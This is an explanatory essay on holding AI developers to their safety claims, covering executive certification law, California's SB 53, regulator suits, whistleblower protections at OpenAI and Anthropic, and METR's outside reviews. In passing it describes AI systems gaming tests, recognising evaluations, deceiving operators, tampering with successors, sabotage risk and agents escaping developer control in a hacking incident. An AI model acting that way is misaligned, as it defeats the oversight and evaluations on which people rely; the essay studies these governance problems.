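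The effect of certification is hard to isolate, partly because Congress changed many things at once. The act also created a regulator for auditors, restricted the consulting work that auditors could sell to their clients, protected whistleblowers and required outside audits of large companies' internal controls. Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, collapsed in the same year, which would have frightened other auditors even without a new law. Certification soon applied to every listed company, so researchers had no similar group of uncertified US companies to track over several years for comparison. The number of corrected accounts rose until 2006 and then fell, but this is hard to interpret because a rise can mean either more misreporting or better detection.

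Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys found in 2008 that executives may also have changed how they flattered profits. After the act, companies relied less on accounting estimates and more on real business decisions, such as cutting research spending or offering discounts to bring sales forward. An executive can truthfully certify accounts that record a harmful cut in research. An AI executive who had to certify test results might similarly report them accurately but choose easier tests.

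### The enforcement record

The 2002 order also covered HealthSouth, a chain of rehabilitation hospitals whose founder and chief executive, Richard Scrushy, certified its accounts that August. The SEC later alleged that senior officers, worried about the coming certification, had raised the company's fraud with Scrushy beforehand. He allegedly agreed to stop insisting on inflated earnings, but then certified false accounts for 2001. If the allegation is right, the prospect of signing made HealthSouth's executives nervous about continuing the fraud but did not lead them to admit it.

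Scrushy was the first chief executive tried for false certification under the act. All five of HealthSouth's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty in a fraud of about $2.7 billion, and they testified against him. His lawyers argued that his subordinates had deceived him, and in June 2005 a jury acquitted him on every count. Four years later, a judge in a shareholders' lawsuit held him responsible for the fraud and ordered him to pay nearly $2.9 billion. Civil courts require less proof than criminal ones, so an executive acquitted of false certification may still owe ruinous damages for the fraud.

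The SEC could use section 302's lower standard against executives who were merely careless, but it rarely does. According to the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the agency brought fewer than two dozen actions from 2020 to 2024 alleging false certification by chief executives or finance chiefs, although it filed 784 enforcement actions of all kinds in fiscal 2023 alone. It has never brought a case solely for negligent certification, and apparently only one solely for knowingly false certification. It usually adds the charge to a fraud case it would have brought anyway. Most of the executives it pursues run very small listed companies.

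Suppose that 5,000 companies each file four reports a year with two signatures on each. Their officers would sign 200,000 certifications in five years, or more than 8,000 for each action the SEC brought. Nobody knows how many of those certifications were false, so this ratio does not show how likely a dishonest signer is to be caught. The fraud cases also punish some executives who signed falsely, even when the charge is not false certification. But an executive at a large company who signs without checking has little reason to fear section 302, even though a negligence rule should change exactly that behaviour.

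### SB 1047 and its compliance statement

California came close to requiring AI executives to sign. Early versions of SB 1047, a 2024 bill by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the most powerful models to certify each year that they were complying with the bill's safety rules. The chief technology officer or someone more senior would have signed under penalty of perjury and sent the certification to a new state agency. A summary of one version, reproduced by the bill tracker LegiPlex, refers to "expanding the scope of the crime of perjury".

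Perjury in California requires a person to state something they know to be false, so some people in the industry had an exaggerated fear that founders could go to prison over an honest mistake. Wiener nevertheless removed the criminal penalty in August 2024. The later text, as LegiPlex records it, required a statement of compliance to the state attorney general and, from 2026, an annual third-party audit. A senior officer still had to sign the statement, but lying in it would no longer have been perjury.

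In the inequality for honesty, Wiener had reduced L, the loss on exposure, by removing a deterrent from the bill. The amended bill also added an auditor who might discover a false statement, which raised p, the chance of exposure. That could have been a good trade, since authorities have seldom enforced the penalties for false certification of accounts. It was never tested, because Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in late September 2024.

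### SB 53's ban on false statements

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It bans certain false statements by AI companies but requires no executive to sign anything. Its text, in Public.law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, prohibits frontier developers, which train the most computationally demanding models, from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers also must not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own safety frameworks.

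SB 53's ban exempts a developer's statements only if they are both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so a developer that sincerely believes an unreasonable claim can still break the law. On this point SB 53 is stricter than a perjury rule and closer to section 302. The ban also cannot easily push developers into silence, because large developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model.

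Only the attorney general can seek the penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only large developers are liable, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025). A California Assembly committee analysis lists the good-faith exception and a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million among the late changes to the bill. Since the company pays, the person who approved a false statement might lose nothing.

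The first public accusation came within weeks, in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had classed the model as High risk for cybersecurity, and the Midas Project argued that the framework therefore required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging research. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that those safeguards were necessary only if the model could also operate independently for long periods, and that its tests suggested the model could not. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test of such independence. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

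An executive who had certified compliance in that case would have had a reasonable defence. Companies cannot write their own accounting rules, but an AI developer writes its own safety framework and can leave it vague. A heavier penalty for false certification would give the developer another reason to keep it vague.

The summer's break-in at Hugging Face exposed a different gap. At a hearing on 10 August, a state official said the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for a mandatory report, according to Mission Local. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as a bargain in which the state trusts companies to manage risks and disclose their evidence, and public bodies verify their claims. Judging by the hearing, that verification seemed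 to be missing.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta revealed in early October that the state had subpoenaed OpenAI (Law360, *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*), and he sued the company on 16 November. California accuses OpenAI of building agents "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect" users (Bonk, 2026, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*). That accusation is about how OpenAI ran its systems, and California would not have to show that OpenAI had made a false safety statement to prove it. The case may therefore provide little evidence of how the ban works. As of early December, California does not appear to have fined any developer under the ban.

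### Consumer protection law

Governments can also pursue false safety claims under much older laws, such as the general federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces. In mid-October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an inquiry that began that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) that the commission then demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and force changes to its models.

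To show deception, the FTC must prove that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important to them, but it does not need to prove intent. It usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement, and must instead obtain an order and then fine the company if it breaks that order. The demand for testimony, like a certification, makes individual executives answer for the company's claim, but an executive who must certify knows about the personal risk before the company makes the claim.

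Florida is trying to impose personal liability without any certification. In June 2026 it sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that the company had concealed serious risks of ChatGPT (Fortune, 2026). In the complaint, the Florida Attorney General seeks to hold Altman personally liable for alleged "reckless and willful conduct". Florida will have to establish what Altman knew. It will also have to establish which of the company's claims were his, which a signed certification would have settled in advance.

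### Certifying accounts and certifying safety

An officer who certifies accounts is mostly describing the past. The company either received the money or did not, thousands of pages of rules define what counts as revenue, and an auditor can check the records years later. An officer who certified that an AI system was fit to hold authority would be predicting how it would behave in situations that had not yet arisen, with no agreed rules for judging whether it was fit. If the certification were false, people might not find out until the system did serious harm, and an unfit system could run for years without doing any.

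Accounts contain predictions too, so the contrast is not absolute. A bank, for example, has to estimate how many of its borrowers will default. Its officers do not promise that the estimate will prove correct, but they can face penalties if they did not believe it or hid evidence against it. In a 2015 case about the pharmacy company Omnicare, the US Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to opinions in share offering documents. It held that a sincere opinion can still mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about the basis for it.

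An AI executive could likewise certify the basis for a safety claim and leave the claim itself as an opinion.

| What the officer might certify | What could prove it false |
|---|---|
| The company ran every test that its framework requires | Records of the tests |
| The published report includes every important unfavourable result | The unpublished results, or an employee who saw them |
| The safety staff have no serious objection that the report omits | Internal messages and the staff's testimony |
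| The system is fit to hold authority | Perhaps only a serious failure |

An investigator could check the first three statements within weeks, so a penalty for lying in them would have some deterrent effect. The statements would also make it harder for an executive to plead ignorance, especially if the law punished carelessness, as section 302 does. But they would not make weak tests stronger. A developer could run every required test, publish every result and still be wrong about a model that behaved well only because it recognised the tests.

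AI companies that sell shares to the public will soon face part of this regime. Section 302 covers the whole of each annual and quarterly report, so after Anthropic's share offering, its two top officers will have to vouch for material statements about AI risk in those reports as well as for the accounts. But this requirement protects investors, and a danger that fell entirely on other people might not be material to the share price.

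Race pressure would weaken the fines more than the threat of prison. If a successful release would add $1 billion to the value of a founder's shares, a $5 million fine, even if it were certain, would take back half a percent of the gain. A prison sentence does not become easier to bear as the company grows, and neither the company nor an insurer can serve it for the executive. But to secure one, prosecutors would have to convince a jury that the executive knew the system was unfit, even though the company's own researchers might have disagreed about whether it was. In Scrushy's case, prosecutors failed to convince the jury even with five former finance chiefs as witnesses.

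## Employees who can contradict the company: whistleblowing at OpenAI and elsewhere

An AI developer's own staff are the people most likely to know that its attestation is false, because they run the tests and see the results that the company leaves out. If they can speak without risking their jobs or savings, a false attestation is riskier for the company, and outsiders have more reason to believe what the company says. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements gave departing staff a strong reason to keep quiet. Three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026 say their dismissals now have a similar effect on the remaining staff.

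### How the chance of exposure grows

Suppose N employees know that an attestation is false, and each has an independent chance r of exposing it. The chance that at least one of them does so is

p = 1 − (1 − r)ᴺ.

| Employees who know | p if each has a 1% chance of speaking | p if each has a 0.1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 50 | 39% | 5% |
| 200 | 87% | 18% |

This is the same p as in the inequality for honesty, where it had to exceed 50% to keep the developer in the $10 billion example honest. Passing that threshold would take 69 informed employees if each had a 1% chance of speaking, or 693 if fear cut that chance to 0.1%.

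The formula assumes that employees decide independently, but they rarely do. When a company fires someone for speaking out, everyone else hears about it. When most of the staff own shares, bad news about a model costs all of them money at once. People who joined because they trusted the company's approach to safety may also misread a worrying test result in the same way.

Suppose there is a 60% chance that a shared fear or belief keeps every employee silent, and that otherwise each employee independently has a 2.5% chance of speaking. The average employee still has a 1% chance of speaking, but the chance that at least one of 200 employees speaks falls from 87% to just under 40%, and adding employees can't raise it above 40%.

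Employees may also leave the job to one another. In 1985 the sociologist Andreas Diekmann described this problem as the volunteer's dilemma. Each person gains b if anyone speaks, but whoever speaks pays a cost, c, which is smaller than b. In the equilibrium where everyone behaves alike, each person is indifferent between speaking and waiting, so c must equal b times the chance that nobody else speaks. The chance of exposure is then

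1 − (c/b)ᴺᐟ⁽ᴺ⁻¹⁾.

If speaking up harms an employee half as much as exposure benefits each of them, two employees expose the falsehood 75% of the time and 200 employees only about 50% of the time, because each of the 200 is much more inclined to wait for someone else to speak. Reducing the harm to a tenth of the benefit raises the figure for 200 employees to about 90%. Real employees differ more than this model allows, and some would speak whatever their colleagues did. Still, making it safer to speak raises the chance of exposure under both formulas, while telling more people raises it under only one.

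### OpenAI's exit agreements

In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking confidential information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner later said the alleged leak was a brainstorming document he had shared with outside researchers months earlier. He also said OpenAI had told him it was firing him rather than just warning him because he had written a memo criticising its security.

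The next month, the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI required departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or disclose that the agreement existed. Those who did not sign within 60 days could lose their vested equity, meaning shares or similar rights they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*).

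Former employees are usually freer to speak than current ones because the company can no longer fire them. The exit agreements, however, gave them a large financial reason not to complain. The secrecy clause made matters worse because outsiders who heard no complaints could not know about this incentive.

OpenAI withdrew the terms within days of the report. Sam Altman said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision and that it embarrassed him. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to cancel equity. OpenAI told former employees that it would not use that power and released them from the promise not to criticise it unless the promise was mutual.

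Publicity worked quickly in this case, but only because Kokotajlo had been willing to lose the money. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements had required staff to waive their right to federal whistleblower rewards. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make legally protected disclosures.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* They complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

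VCPost's *Former OpenAI Workers Issue Stark Warning* (2024) lists the four things they asked of AI companies:

- no agreements that stop people from criticising the company over risks
- a confidential channel for raising concerns
- a culture that permits open criticism
- no retaliation against employees who make confidential information about risks public

The last request was the most contentious, because it would let employees publish company secrets. The signers limited it to cases where other channels had failed, and accepted that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process if one existed. They wanted that process to send reports to the company's board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.

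OpenAI responded that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline", as Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported. A hotline helps employees whose concerns the company has not yet heard, but it does much less for those whose managers have already rejected their concerns.

Platformer criticised the signers for giving few details of the dangers they feared. That was a fair complaint, since outsiders can't easily assess a general warning. But the confidentiality agreements the signers were protesting against may have prevented them from saying more.

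### Three dismissals in autumn 2026

OpenAI's disputes with its safety staff continued after it dropped the exit terms. In January 2026 it fired a senior safety executive within weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Such cases are hard to judge from outside, because an employer that wants to punish critics can usually find another reason to fire them.

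Around the end of September, OpenAI dismissed three more safety employees: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the summer's break-in at Hugging Face. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate independently. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the dismissals on 1 October. It said the three had allegedly passed confidential company information to an outside AI safety organisation, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026).

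OpenAI said an internal investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several violations, but did not specify them or connect them with METR (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

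The researchers published their own account on 8 October in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, including the board's Safety and Security Committee. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that OpenAI was still writing its rules for the Hugging Face investigation while it was under way, and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood. Korbak says OpenAI told him orally, not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replied publicly that talking to METR had been his job.

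Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, which broadly means that people can check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. The letter says he kept his managers informed, believed senior leaders supported the work, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

OpenAI told Wang that she had accessed an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. According to the letter, she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

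All three deny being the source of a press article suggesting that Astra's design made it harder to monitor. They say the article damaged their work.

Outsiders cannot tell which side is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it cannot publish without revealing the information it was trying to protect, and any company must be able to dismiss people who pass on its secrets. But OpenAI could have privately given each researcher a written reason. That would have made it harder for either side to change its story and shown the remaining staff which rule to follow.

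The researchers say they were doing authorised work, so they are not whistleblowers in the usual sense. Their dismissals could frighten colleagues more than the firing of a leaker would, because employees who answer an approved evaluator's questions expect to be safe, while leakers know the risk. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

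Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argued that the dismissals showed the danger of letting AI companies do so. Koch helps AI whistleblowers and is not a neutral observer. By the end of October, 20 House Democrats had asked Altman to protect whistleblowers, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. They also wanted OpenAI to keep its pause on models until there was independent oversight.

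### Anthropic's reporting channel

Anthropic promises in its scaling policy that employees can report possible violations anonymously or under their own names. They can choose between at least two recipients, the Responsible Scaling Officer and an executive who does not report to him. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The company also promises to investigate each report, record its findings and protect the person who made it from retaliation.

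The board receives a quarterly update on all such reports, whether or not the company found them justified. This makes it harder for an executive to bury a complaint by dismissing it. If the company substantiates a report that involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly. It "may" also tell the public but does not have to.

In March 2026, Anthropic posted an update that added more reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation. That should help people who have noticed something odd but hesitate to accuse anyone.

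Anthropic also limits its use of non-disparagement terms, which forbid a person to criticise the company. It will not use them in a way that could discourage current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly, and anyone who signs such a clause may disclose that it exists. In July 2024, co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some of Anthropic's past non-disparagement agreements had been unclear about whether signers could disclose them, and said the company would not enforce any past agreement against anyone who raised safety concerns.

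This promise removes the main faults of OpenAI's old exit terms, but it covers only criticism. A former employee may be free to say she thinks a model is unsafe but still be barred from disclosing the test results that convinced her.

The 200 informed employees in the example equal the minimum number who receive Anthropic's unredacted Risk Reports. These recipients can compare the reports with the public versions, and under its policy Anthropic expects them to object if a redaction hides something important. Their silence would be weaker evidence if most of them were senior staff with large shareholdings, because they would be less likely to speak than 200 employees chosen at random, and more likely to stay silent together.

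The channel's main weakness is that every recipient works for the company or sits on its board. The policy also has no special rule for complaints about the chief executive, who decides with the officer whether a Risk Report is adequate. An employee who thought both men had approved a misleading report could still take the complaint to another recipient.

### What the law protects

California's SB 53, which restricts developers' false statements about catastrophic risk, also protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a violation of SB 53, or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

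Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel, update the employee who made a report monthly on any investigation, and inform directors and officers every quarter. Part of Anthropic's promise to its staff is therefore now a legal duty, which the company cannot remove by changing its policy.

The European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive is broader. It covers contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees, and protects people who report breaches of EU law in a list of areas. The AI Act adds breaches of its own rules to that list from August 2026. Whistleblowers may go straight to the authorities, but the directive protects those who go to the press only in certain cases, such as when the authorities fail to act in time or the public is in imminent danger.

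The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The following June, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Both proposals were still awaiting a vote when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August 2026.

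| | Who is protected | What they may report | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | Catastrophic dangers and violations of the law itself | Contractors, staff in other jobs, lesser dangers, disclosures to the press |
| EU law | Employees, contractors, applicants and former staff | Breaches of listed EU laws, including the AI Act | Dangers that breach no rule |
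| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Employees; the defence bill version adds contractors | "Substantial and specific" dangers to public health, public safety or national security, as well as violations | Not in force when last reported |

An employee who expected a model to cause ten deaths would have to find a violation of the law to report, because ten deaths would fall below SB 53's threshold for a catastrophic risk. An engineer outside the safety teams who noticed a problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report illegal acts.

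Sayidali and colleagues prefer the federal bill because it would protect reports of serious dangers that are neither catastrophic nor illegal. It would protect employees who turned out to be wrong, as long as their belief was reasonable. It would also stop companies from using employment contracts to force disputes into private arbitration, where the public would not hear about them. Sayidali and colleagues still see gaps in the bill, but they campaign for whistleblowers and would be expected to want more.

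None of these measures clearly covers what OpenAI's three researchers say they did. SB 53 protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. METR is a private nonprofit, so an employee who gives it information without permission probably has no protection under that law, even if the developer invited METR to investigate.

Securities law may help more as developers list their shares. Sarbanes-Oxley protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders, even if they report it to their managers. The SEC also pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the money collected when a successful case results in penalties of more than $1 million. A researcher who could show that a company had misled investors about its safety tests might therefore receive protection and a reward, but only because the false claim harmed investors.

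### Evidence from other industries

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) traced how 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004 came to light. Employees exposed 17% of the cases that staff or outsiders revealed, more than either auditors (10%) or the SEC (7%), which are officially responsible for finding fraud.

Rewards seemed to matter a great deal. Under the False Claims Act, someone who reveals a fraud against the US government can receive 15–30% of the money recovered. Health care companies are especially vulnerable to such claims because the government pays so many of their bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% of those in other industries. Health care differs in other ways too, so rewards may not explain the whole gap. The study covers only frauds that somebody detected, so it cannot show how often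 employees knew of a fraud and said nothing.

A comparable reward would be hard to fund from AI safety fines. SB 53 offers no reward, but if it paid a whistleblower 30% of its maximum fine of $1 million, they would get $300,000 for a single violation, less than a fifth of the equity that Kokotajlo stood to lose.

In research they summarised in 2018, Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch analysed more than 1.2 million complaints that employees of 936 listed US companies had made through internal reporting systems. Companies whose employees used these systems more later had fewer legal problems. An increase of one standard deviation in use was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less paid in settlements over three years.

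That suggests that a hotline that receives few reports is a bad sign, though it does not prove that the reports prevented the lawsuits, since well-run companies may both encourage complaints and break fewer laws. If Anthropic published how many reports its channel received each year, zero would be more worrying than 20.

Whistleblowing may also change how a company behaves afterwards. Jaron Wilde's 2017 study examined companies whose employees had alleged, in complaints to the US government, that they were retaliated against for reporting financial wrongdoing. Compared with similar companies, these companies became less likely to misreport their accounts and less aggressive in avoiding tax, and the change lasted at least two years. The comparison reduces the concern that they improved partly because they had been unusually bad before.

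Employees who speak out often suffer for it. In 82% of the cases where Dyck, Morse and Zingales could name the employee, that person claimed they were fired, quit under pressure or were given very different duties. In a 2020 survey by the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, a US nonprofit, 79% of American employees who had reported misconduct said they had experienced retaliation, up from 44% in 2017. Both figures rely on the employees' own accounts, and the survey counts much milder treatment than dismissal as retaliation.

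Whistleblower laws have often failed to protect employees. Richard Moberly examined the first three years of complaints under Sarbanes-Oxley's whistleblower provisions and found that only 3.6% of employees won at the first stage and 6.5% on appeal. Some complaints were presumably unfounded, but many failed because the law did not cover the employee, the employer or the report. This suggests that a law as narrow as SB 53 may also leave many employees unprotected.

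Money can make employees less afraid to report problems, even when it isn't a reward for reporting. Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos found in 2021 that employees made more complaints about workplace safety when their state raised its unemployment benefits, which reduced the income they would lose if fired. An AI developer could similarly promise to pay a year's salary, and leave vested equity untouched, if it dismissed anyone who had recently raised a safety concern. The promise would cost little if the company seldom dismissed such people.

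### When the concern is a forecast

Almost all of this research concerns misconduct that has already happened. For example, a company recorded a sale it never made, or ignored a safety rule, and an employee with the right document can prove it. AI researchers often worry about something that may happen later, such as a model deceiving its operators once it has more freedom. Colleagues with the same test results may honestly disagree about that risk, as Morton Thiokol's engineers and managers did about the O-rings.

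A forecast is also difficult to check afterwards. If the company releases the model and nothing goes wrong, the employee's warning may have been mistaken, or the risk may have been real and harm avoided by luck. An investigator cannot tell which by reading the accounts, and the employee cannot easily show that a dismissal was unjust.

When honest people disagree this much, an objection is less informative. Suppose again that 700 of 1,000 systems are fit and 300 are unfit. At least one employee objects to 87% of the unfit systems but also to 60% of the fit ones, because in a large company someone usually has doubts. Objections are then raised to 261 unfit systems and 420 fit ones, so a system that draws an objection has a 38% chance of being unfit, only slightly more than the original 30%. Silence is more informative, because only 39 of the 319 systems that draw no objection, or about 12%,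 are unfit. But outsiders can draw that conclusion only if they know that employees were free to object.

Staff also cannot report problems they have not noticed. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened the state's lawsuit against OpenAI, notes the company's claim that it learned of the attack on Hugging Face only when Hugging Face told it. If that is true, even perfect whistleblower protections would not have led staff to warn anyone in time.

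The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give the state full details. Some employees presumably know what happened in those incidents, and an investigator could check their accounts against the company's records. A whistleblower who reports a hidden incident, a skipped test or a missing result can be useful even when people disagree about how dangerous the model is.

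## Outside reviewers invited in: METR at Anthropic and the OpenAI pilots

Whistleblowers disclose what a company would rather keep private, but a developer can also invite outsiders in and let them publish what they find. Until recently, outside reviewers usually tested a model shortly before its release or commented on a report the developer had written. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began admitting embedded evaluators, who work for another organisation but are based at the developer and have access to its internal systems.

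Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why tests of a finished model miss so much. A misaligned model could do serious damage while only the developer's staff are using it, for instance by tampering with its successor. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place a model runs, and nobody can judge those by testing the model alone. A model may also recognise the tests. Apollo adds that the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development than outsiders usually tested models. Apollo does this kind of work, so it gains if developers accept the argument, but anyone can check the reasoning.

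### What a developer has to settle in advance

An invitation to outside reviewers means little if the developer can withdraw any part of it that becomes inconvenient. The choice of reviewer matters first. Suppose again that 700 of 1,000 systems are fit, and that a competent reviewer gives a favorable report to 90% of the fit systems and, by mistake, to 20% of the unfit ones. Then 630 fit systems and 60 unfit ones get favorable reports, so a system with a favorable report has a 91% chance of being fit.

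If the developer can approach three such reviewers and publish only the most favorable report, an unfit system has a 49% chance of getting at least one good report, assuming the reviewers' errors are independent. Almost every fit system gets one too, so the chance that a system with a good published report is fit falls from 91% to 83%. Naming the reviewer before the work begins prevents this.

A developer that can veto publication will block the bad reports and allow the good ones. This doesn't help the developer if everyone knows that the reviewer examined every system, because outsiders will treat a missing report as a bad one. In the example, 310 systems get bad reports, and only 70 of them (23%) are fit.

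But suppose developers have only a random half of their systems reviewed and don't announce the reviews beforehand. A system without a report may then never have been reviewed, and its chance of being fit is 59%. If a developer keeps quiet about a failed review, outsiders will put the system's chance of being fit at 59% instead of 23%. A developer that insists on a veto should therefore at least announce each review before it knows the result.

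Redactions are harder to prohibit, since a reviewer with deep access will see trade secrets and information that could help criminals. The reviewer can still tell readers that the company cut something and whether the conclusions depended on the missing material. Otherwise readers can't tell whether the evidence was thin or the company removed it.

Delay can make a report useless even if the company cuts nothing from it. METR's two reviews of Anthropic's August Risk Report covered the models the company had on 15 July but came out on 20 October and 5 November, more than three months later. When developers release new models every few months, a warning delayed by a further 90 days could arrive after the model it concerned had been replaced.

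The reviewer must also be able to ask for more evidence and to say publicly when the company refuses. If the company can end the arrangement at any time, the reviewer has to weigh every criticism against the risk of losing access.

### Anthropic's terms

Since April 2026, Anthropic's scaling policy has let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewer, so the choice is not entirely up to the company's executives. The trustees don't profit from a release, so they have less reason than the executives to want a lenient reviewer. But the power helps only if the trustees use it, and the reviewer still depends on the company for information.

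Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls for evaluators who have expertise in assessing advanced models, including in how evaluations can go wrong, and who don't own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, so it shows evaluators the information and lets them publish evidence and conclusions.

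No reviewer can fully meet the condition about operational dependence. METR took no payment for its latest assessment of Anthropic, but it can study the company's internal systems only as long as the company allows it.

### METR's early reviews

The series began in October 2025 with METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic gave METR the redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could compare what the company knew with what it planned to tell the public.

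In March 2026, METR reviewed the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR had the full text, including five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. It also had a draft of the company's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (METR, 2026).

METR published separate reviews of the version dated 11 February and of a revised version it received on 3 March. It did the same in May, when it reviewed the February Risk Report's section on automated research. This practice is useful because if a reviewer comments privately and then publishes only a verdict on the corrected report, readers will think the company got it right the first time.

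The May review best shows what a critical reader can find. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of the research itself.

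METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. Anthropic had reached the right conclusion without showing that it was right, so outsiders had reason to worry about whether to trust the company's next assessment, even if they could be reassured about that model.

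METR also ran an exercise with four companies at once, to study the risk from AI agents that the companies used internally. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. METR could state that, apart from cuts noted in the text, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. A joint exercise suits competing companies because each can open its systems knowing that its rivals are doing the same.

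### The review Anthropic could have vetoed

In its August Risk Report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's opinion of that argument on 20 October. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it but did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments.

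The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

That last criticism is the most serious for anyone deciding how far to trust an attestation. If Anthropic's methods would have produced the same reassuring report about a more dangerous model, the report gives outsiders little new evidence.

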